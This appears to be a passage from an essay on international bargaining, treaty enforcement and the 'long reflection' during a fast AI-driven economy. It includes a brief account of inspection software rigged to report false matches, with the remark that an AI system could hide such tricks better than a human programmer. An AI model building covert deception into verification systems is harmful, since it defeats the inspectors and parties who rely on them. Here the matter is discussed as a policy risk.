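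Secure actors who don't reach a bargain keep competing, so the most important information is how fast each will grow. Suppose two equal countries are negotiating over the Sun's output. Without a deal, they would claim it in fifty years, in proportion to their economies. One country knows that it will grow 5 percentage points a year faster, so it expects to get 92%. The other believes the gap is only one point and expects to keep 38%. No division can give both what they expect, even if both would gain from avoiding a scramble.

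The faster country could show the other its evidence, but doing so might reveal the technology behind its growth. Assadi gives a similar military example, in which the United States may be unable to prove that its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike without helping an enemy find them.

Even if the parties agree on the facts, they may not trust each other to keep a bargain. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and that country accepts 60% of the disputed resources instead of fighting. Assadi points out that those resources make it stronger, so it may soon return with new demands.

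A strong defensive advantage makes this less of a problem for a one-off division, because each side can keep its part by force. But it makes promises of continuing restraint harder to enforce, because the same defences protect anyone who cheats. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, withdrew in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. If no country could attack another, the others would have even fewer ways to respond to one that broke a limit on growth.

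Actors who cannot attack each other can still respond to cheating by breaking the limit themselves. Forethought argues that the United States and China would find it hard to hide cheating from each other's spies, so each would expect the other to retaliate. One of them could start by limiting the power stations it builds and see whether the other followed. Power stations are also easier to monitor than software. But when growth could be very fast, a cheat gains a lot before anyone notices. If one of two equal actors grows 20 percentage points a year faster for six months, its share rises from 50% to only 52.5%, but if it grows 200 points faster, its share rises to 73%.

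### The faster grower's reason to wait

An actor that keeps growing faster can expect better terms later. Suppose two actors will divide a fixed prize, such as the Sun's output, in proportion to their sizes on the day they sign. If the faster one has a share p and the growth gap is d, a year's delay raises its share by a fraction of about (1 − p) × d. Delay also has a yearly cost, r, which combines the actor's impatience with the risk that something ruins the prize. The faster actor does best to keep waiting until

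(1 − p) × d = r

Suppose the two start equal and r is 3%. With a gap of 2 points, the faster actor gains only 1% a year by waiting, so it signs immediately. With a gap of 20 points, it waits almost nine years, until it has 85% of the total.

The slower actor can avoid this outcome by offering a deal early. The faster actor values 85% in nine years about as much as 66% today. If the slower actor offers 66% now, it keeps 34% instead of 15%, and the faster actor is about as well off. But the slower actor has to believe the forecast to make that offer. It may instead hope that the gap will close, as most gaps between countries have, and each year it waits increases the share it will eventually have to offer.

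A shared danger makes the faster actor more willing to sign an agreement. If waiting adds a 5% yearly risk of ruining the prize, r rises to 8%, and the faster actor in the example signs after two years, with a 60% share. Rapid growth can itself be such a danger. Forethought expects most decision-makers in the United States and China to want to slow a very fast intelligence explosion, because they could lose their own positions if the economy doubled every six months.

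An actor that is ahead but might not stay ahead has a reason to sign early. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first called for a slowdown in September. Its rivals had good reason to ask whether the terms would lock in its lead, though that lead doesn't make the proposal a bad one.

Agreement should be easiest while nobody knows who will grow fastest. Two equal countries might each have an even chance of ending up with 85% or 15%, and most people would prefer a guaranteed half. Forethought similarly argues that, for the United States, a guaranteed 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. This argument applies only to actors that value extra resources less the more they have. The rivals described earlier, who value growth for its own sake, would gladly take the gamble.

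### Leverage without force

International organisations that cannot use force mostly rely on aid and access to markets. Assadi gives the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries develop civilian nuclear power but withholds that help if it finds they are trying to build weapons. The Montreal Protocol used both rewards and penalties. Its members banned trade in the restricted chemicals with countries that had not ratified it. They gave developing countries ten extra years to meet each obligation. They also set up a fund, which IISD reports has supported more than 10,000 projects worth over $4.2 billion.

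Slower-growing actors could threaten to stop trading with a rival that refuses to give up a harmful practice. Suppose the rival would lose a tenth of its output as a result. A practice that adds 2 percentage points to its yearly growth would make up the loss in about five years, while one that adds 20 points would do so in six months. A trade ban is therefore a much weaker threat when growth is fast, unless it cuts off something the rival needs to grow.

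Chips are the best current example of such a necessity. Essential parts of the supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and new factories take a long time to build. Forethought expects this to give those countries considerable bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. It suggests that America's allies could strengthen their position by building more chip factories and data centres. A leader can also use chips as leverage. Wiblin argues that stricter American export controls would put the United States in a stronger position if it ever wanted an AI treaty with China.

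Slower actors have more leverage if they negotiate as a bloc. If one of four equal actors grows faster than the rest, it can ignore a complaint from a single trading partner but would find it hard to do without all three. The bloc has to act early, because with a growth gap of 20 points its share of the total falls from 75% to 29% in ten years. Each member is also tempted to make a private deal with the faster actor, which would weaken the others.

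A temporary agreement may be easier to get. When the United States and its partners founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, they signed interim agreements. They began negotiating permanent ones five years later, which took another four years. Forethought reports that the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join, and it recommends putting expiry dates on agreements where nobody yet knows the right answer, as with resources in space.

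Temporary terms favour the faster grower if they do not limit growth in the meantime. If its rival grew 20 percentage points a year faster, a country that signed as an equal would have 27% of the total when the next negotiation began five years later. It should therefore insist on either a limit to growth during the interim or a promise that the permanent terms will use the original shares.

### Can AI speed up agreement as much as growth?

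If growth gaps become ten times larger, governments have to reach agreements ten times faster for the slower-growing side to sign from the same position. AI could speed up some parts of the process much more than others. The Law of the Sea took six years to reach a conference, nine to negotiate and twelve to enter into force. If AI had cut the negotiation to a week, it would still have taken eighteen years. Those years depended on governments deciding to begin and then to ratify, and they may not want machines to make those decisions.

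Assadi thinks AI assistants could help leaders foresee the consequences of their actions, handle complicated negotiations and keep their tempers. He suggests the First World War might never have happened if the leaders of Germany, Russia and Austria had realised they were starting a total war. He expects bargaining to improve somewhat, because the ability to bargain is useful to almost everyone. However, the faster-growing side will probably have the better AI and could use it to get better terms.

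Technology could also help the parties share information. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. If someone could adapt them for this use, a country might prove how fast it was growing without revealing how. Reliable lie detectors would let leaders show that they meant what they said. But Assadi warns that technology might equally make deception more effective, and he thinks it is too early to be very confident either way.

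He illustrates the danger with a 2015 programming contest. In its scenario, two countries had agreed to dismantle nuclear warheads, and inspectors relied on software that compared each object with a real warhead and reported only whether they matched. Contestants had to write a program that looked correct to experts but could be made to report a false match. The winning program secretly changed how much of the data it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for destroying fakes while keeping its real weapons. Two rivals that built an inspection system together would each have to worry about tricks like this, and an AI system could probably hide them better than a human programmer.

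Assadi discusses a proposal for enforcing treaties in which countries deposit large sums before a treaty begins and lose them if they break it. A fixed deposit is much less effective when growth is fast. Suppose a country deposits half of its wealth and then cheats. If cheating adds 2 percentage points to its yearly growth, it needs about 35 years to become as rich as it would have been if it had kept its promise, but only three and a half years if cheating adds 20 points. The deposit would have to grow along with the economy, and someone both sides trusted would have to hold it.

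The parties might instead build "treaty bots", robots that enforce an agreement on their own. But, as in the contest, each party would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the design. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to solve this by showing each other their code and committing themselves to a course of action. Assadi doubts this will be easy. If those systems resemble today's neural networks, they may understand and control their own workings little better than people do their brains.

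Countries could avoid rushed negotiations by settling the terms before growth accelerates. They could ratify limits now that take effect at an agreed trigger, such as the space economy reaching a certain size, and build and test the inspection system in the meantime. This would remove most of the delay at the stage when each lost month does the most harm. Everyone would need to be able to measure the trigger, because a country about to pull ahead would have a strong incentive to deny that it had been reached.

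## Can an actor stop to reflect without falling behind?

To negotiate well over growth or unclaimed resources, an actor has to know what it wants from them, and it may need a long time to find out. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have argued that humanity should take that time before it settles the stars. A single actor with growing rivals is in a harder position, because its share may shrink while it thinks.

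### The long reflection

MacAskill named this period the "long reflection". Humanity would first reduce its risk of extinction to almost nothing, then try to work out what is valuable, and only afterwards spread into space or commit to one kind of civilisation. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a period of a million years. Even Aristotle, who devoted his life to such questions, thought slavery was justified, and MacAskill thinks people today are probably making mistakes just as bad. The debate might end in agreement on one aim, or in a compromise that sets aside part of the universe for art and ordinary human flourishing and other parts for pure bliss.

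Ord suggested that the long reflection could last "centuries (or more)", according to the wiki entry *Long reflection*. Even a much longer reflection would be short compared with the future it would shape. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is like seven hours in an eighty-year life, and a million years is like a month. *For A Deep Reflection*, a recent essay in favour of the idea, reports that Ord never meant it as an exact plan. The essay also calls freezing progress for 1,000 years untenable.

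Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, objected that the world changes irreversibly all the time. Within a few decades, many small local choices add up to changes that are extremely hard to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. Hanson thought such control should be called "world government", whereas Ord had hoped that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough to make humanity safe. Hanson also feared that the reflection might never end. People would get used to a static world and come to think it proper, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision forever.

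In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion of the post, one reader replied that humanity could keep making changes that were very hard to reverse, as long as it avoided those that were impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that whether a change is reversible depends on how much people will sacrifice to undo it, and that if no sacrifice is too great, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible.

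Hanson's objection is strong against a ban on all irreversible change, but weaker against a ban on one visible activity. He allowed that the world might slow a few kinds of change for a limited time. For example, MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, credits Ord with the proposal that new space laws could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. Governments would have to watch launch sites, but not everybody's daily life.

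### Two kinds of pause

An actor can stop its own growth without a world government, but its rivals will keep growing. The table shows what happens to an actor that stops while an equal rival continues.

| Rival's growth | Share left after five years | Longest pause that leaves 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 46% | 6.8 years |
| 30% a year (continuous) | 18% | 8 months |
| One doubling a year | 3% | 3.5 months |
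| One doubling a month | almost nothing | 9 days |

In every row, the longest pause is 0.29 of a doubling time. If the actor then grows as fast as its rival again, it loses no more share, but it doesn't recover what it lost. If growth rates rise with size, it keeps losing share even after it resumes growing.

An actor can instead keep investing and delay only its final choices about how to use its resources. It then loses no share. After five years at one doubling a year, it has 32 times its original wealth and still has half of the total, even if its members haven't yet agreed on what the wealth is for. This is Shulman's strategy of expanding first, except that the actor doesn't yet know its own aims.

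The same approach might work even for resources in space. MacAskill thinks small spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny general-purpose robots to another star, where they would build industry and a radio telescope to receive further instructions. A radio message travels faster than any spacecraft. If a probe flies at 99% of the speed of light to a star 10,000 light-years away, its senders can think for another century after launch and their decision will still arrive when the probe does. For a galaxy a billion light-years away, they would have about ten million years, ignoring the expansion of space. In principle, an actor could reflect for as long as MacAskill first suggested without pausing its growth.

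### Choices that will not wait

But an actor that keeps growing has to decide how, and if AI does most of the work, that includes deciding which minds to create and what they should want. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that people could design digital minds that never complain about their servitude and even enjoy it, though it might still be wrong. Nobody knows whether such minds would have experiences that matter. If their number doubles every year, about half of all their working time falls in the most recent year. So if an actor eventually concludes that it has been mistreating them, each year it took to decide will have roughly doubled the total harm.

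Those minds may also take part in the reflection. MacAskill suspects that moral progress may depend on new generations forming their own views. If so, once people can choose their successors' values, they could entrench the morality of their own time, even if they meant to leave the question open.

Methods of growth raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a production method adds five percentage points to yearly growth, and a community can't yet tell whether the method is wrong. If it refuses to use the method for ten years while an equal rival uses it, its share falls from 50% to 38%, a needless loss if it then decides the method was harmless. But if it uses the method in the meantime and then decides the method was wrong, it can't undo what it did.

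The timing of space probes may matter most. In the discussion of Carlsmith's talk, one commenter warned that a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect. The commenter thought this might destroy as much value as competition from actors that want only growth, unless somebody took serious steps to prevent it. If a rival is about to claim a star permanently, waiting a year to decide whether anyone should claim it lets the rival have it.

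A group that starts a year late can sometimes catch up by sending faster probes. Over a billion light-years, a tiny advantage in speed is enough. But for a star 200 light-years away, the late group's probes would have to be about 0.5% faster, which is impossible if everyone's probes already fly at the highest practical speed.

Launching now and sending instructions later avoids the delay, but another commenter on the talk noted that people may never be able to take back a launch. Distant settlements may later fight each other if attackers have the advantage in space. If defenders have it, nobody could stop a settlement that caused terrible suffering, so the defences that give an actor time to think would also make some of its mistakes permanent.

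Even becoming secure may require choices that people would have wanted to reflect on first. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker asks whether humanity could remove the risks to its survival without making any momentous, irreversible decisions. He thinks doing so might require a global government or a single dominant power, and the choice between such systems is surely something a long reflection should consider. An actor that only has to secure itself, where defence takes few resources, faces a much milder version of this problem.

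### Who will be left to decide?

A delay is useful only if the people who eventually make the choice still want to think about it. MacAskill expects people will eventually be able to precisely change their own beliefs and preferences. Some might make themselves permanently certain of their religion or loyal to their party, and others might feel social pressure to do the same. If enough people did this during the delay, reflection would stop before it had made much progress.

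Security may also subtly change people's moral commitments. A commenter on *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* observed that many people become committed altruists because they are desperate about the state of the world. People who grow up after all urgent problems are under control may form weaker or different commitments, and nobody can say in advance whether their judgement would be better or worse.

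The post argues that stopping growth would make people worse at thinking, because business and engineering reward accurate reasoning about the world. Without growth, people can gain only at one another's expense, so they put more effort into political manoeuvring and into arguing that they morally deserve a bigger share. The post recommends reflecting while the economy grows, which also preserves an actor's share. Its case is weaker for moral beliefs than for practical ones, since slave plantations were profitable for centuries and the market did little to correct their owners' views.

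People may also be unwilling to wait for what their wealth could buy them, but consuming a little of it during a short delay would reduce their share only slightly. If a community consumes 1% of its wealth a year and an equal rival consumes nothing, the community still has 48.8% of the total after five years, even if both grow very fast. If wealth doubles about once a year, the community's members would be consuming about thirty times as much at the end as at the start. They would have to leave most of their new wealth alone, but they wouldn't have to live badly. Over 10,000 years, the same habit would reduce their share to practically nothing.

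### How much faster could AI make it?

AI might shorten the reflection itself. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that people with AI help could eventually make more progress in a few years than in 1,000 years without it. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) reports unpublished discussions in which people take seriously the possibility that the reflection would last only weeks. Many very fast AI systems would do most of the thinking, so the number of calendar years would be a poor measure of how much thought had gone into a decision.

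How much an actor loses by pausing its growth to reflect depends on how many times its rivals double before it finishes. At 3% annual growth, a rival doubles about 43 times in 1,000 years. If AI speeds up reflection and growth by the same factor, the rival still doubles 43 times during 1,000 years' worth of reflection, and the actor loses nearly all of its share. To keep 45% of the total, the actor must finish within 0.29 of a rival's doubling time, so AI must speed up reflection about 150 times more than it speeds up growth.

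Thinking could plausibly speed up much more than growth, because it needs only computers, while growth also needs factories, mines and power stations. If output doubled every year, 1,000 years' worth of thinking would have to fit into three and a half months. Reflecting for a few years would take much too long, but reflecting for six weeks would leave the actor with a 48% share. If output doubled every month, even six weeks would leave it with only about 28%.

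### What keeps to human time

AI systems could finish their reasoning long before people were ready to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person will be able to run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years, but doubt that most people will follow the results. For example, someone might learn that, after long reflection, they would no longer buy their partner a birthday present because they could no longer justify putting one person's interests first. Most people would probably buy the present anyway. A good explanation would not always help. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare giving one to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

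In 2018 MacAskill called it reckless to simply tell AI to work out what is right and then do it. He wanted AI systems to supply arguments, and perhaps new moral experiences, while people made the judgements and handed them over only gradually, if at all. This protects people from an AI system's mistakes, but the process can then go no faster than human judgement. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that even sincere help from AI would probably not be enough, because people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are. If that is right, people would have to become better judges first, which could take much longer than the reasoning itself.

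Public consent also takes time. A year of debate before a referendum seems short for a decision about the purpose of civilisation. But if a country stops growing for that year while an equal rival doubles, its share of their combined total falls from a half to a third. If the rival doubles every month, the share falls to about 0.02%. AI could explain the arguments to each voter in an afternoon, but voters would probably still want to discuss them with people they trust and see whether they felt the same way a few months later.

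Experiments on living people are slower still. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill imagines societies trying different ways of life, with migration between them as evidence of which are better. Seeing how children turn out as adults takes about twenty years, however good the AI analysing the results. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that migration can be misleading evidence. A pleasant society where hardly anyone has children might attract many people from one where families are large, even though it could not survive without newcomers. Experiments on simulated people might give answers sooner, but whether they are acceptable is one of the questions the reflection is supposed to settle.

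Trust in whoever runs the process may also depend on a track record, which takes time to build. If an AI adviser predicts what a policy will do over ten years, people must wait ten years to check the prediction. Reasoning without such checks is risky. A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* objected that any step in an argument may contain an error, so the chance of a serious mistake rises with every step that nobody tests against experience. If each step is 99% likely to be sound, a chain of a hundred steps has only a 37% chance of being error-free.

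An actor that keeps investing can do all of this without falling behind, even if it takes decades, provided it can live with its interim choices. Expiry dates could keep laws open to revision, as they can with treaties. Thomas Jefferson proposed a limit of 19 years for every law and constitution, but if the economy doubled every year, a law that old would govern an economy half a million times larger than the one it was written for. MacAskill suggests that laws could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. But if computation doubled every month and a law lapsed after each tenfold increase, the public would have to reconsider it about every three months.
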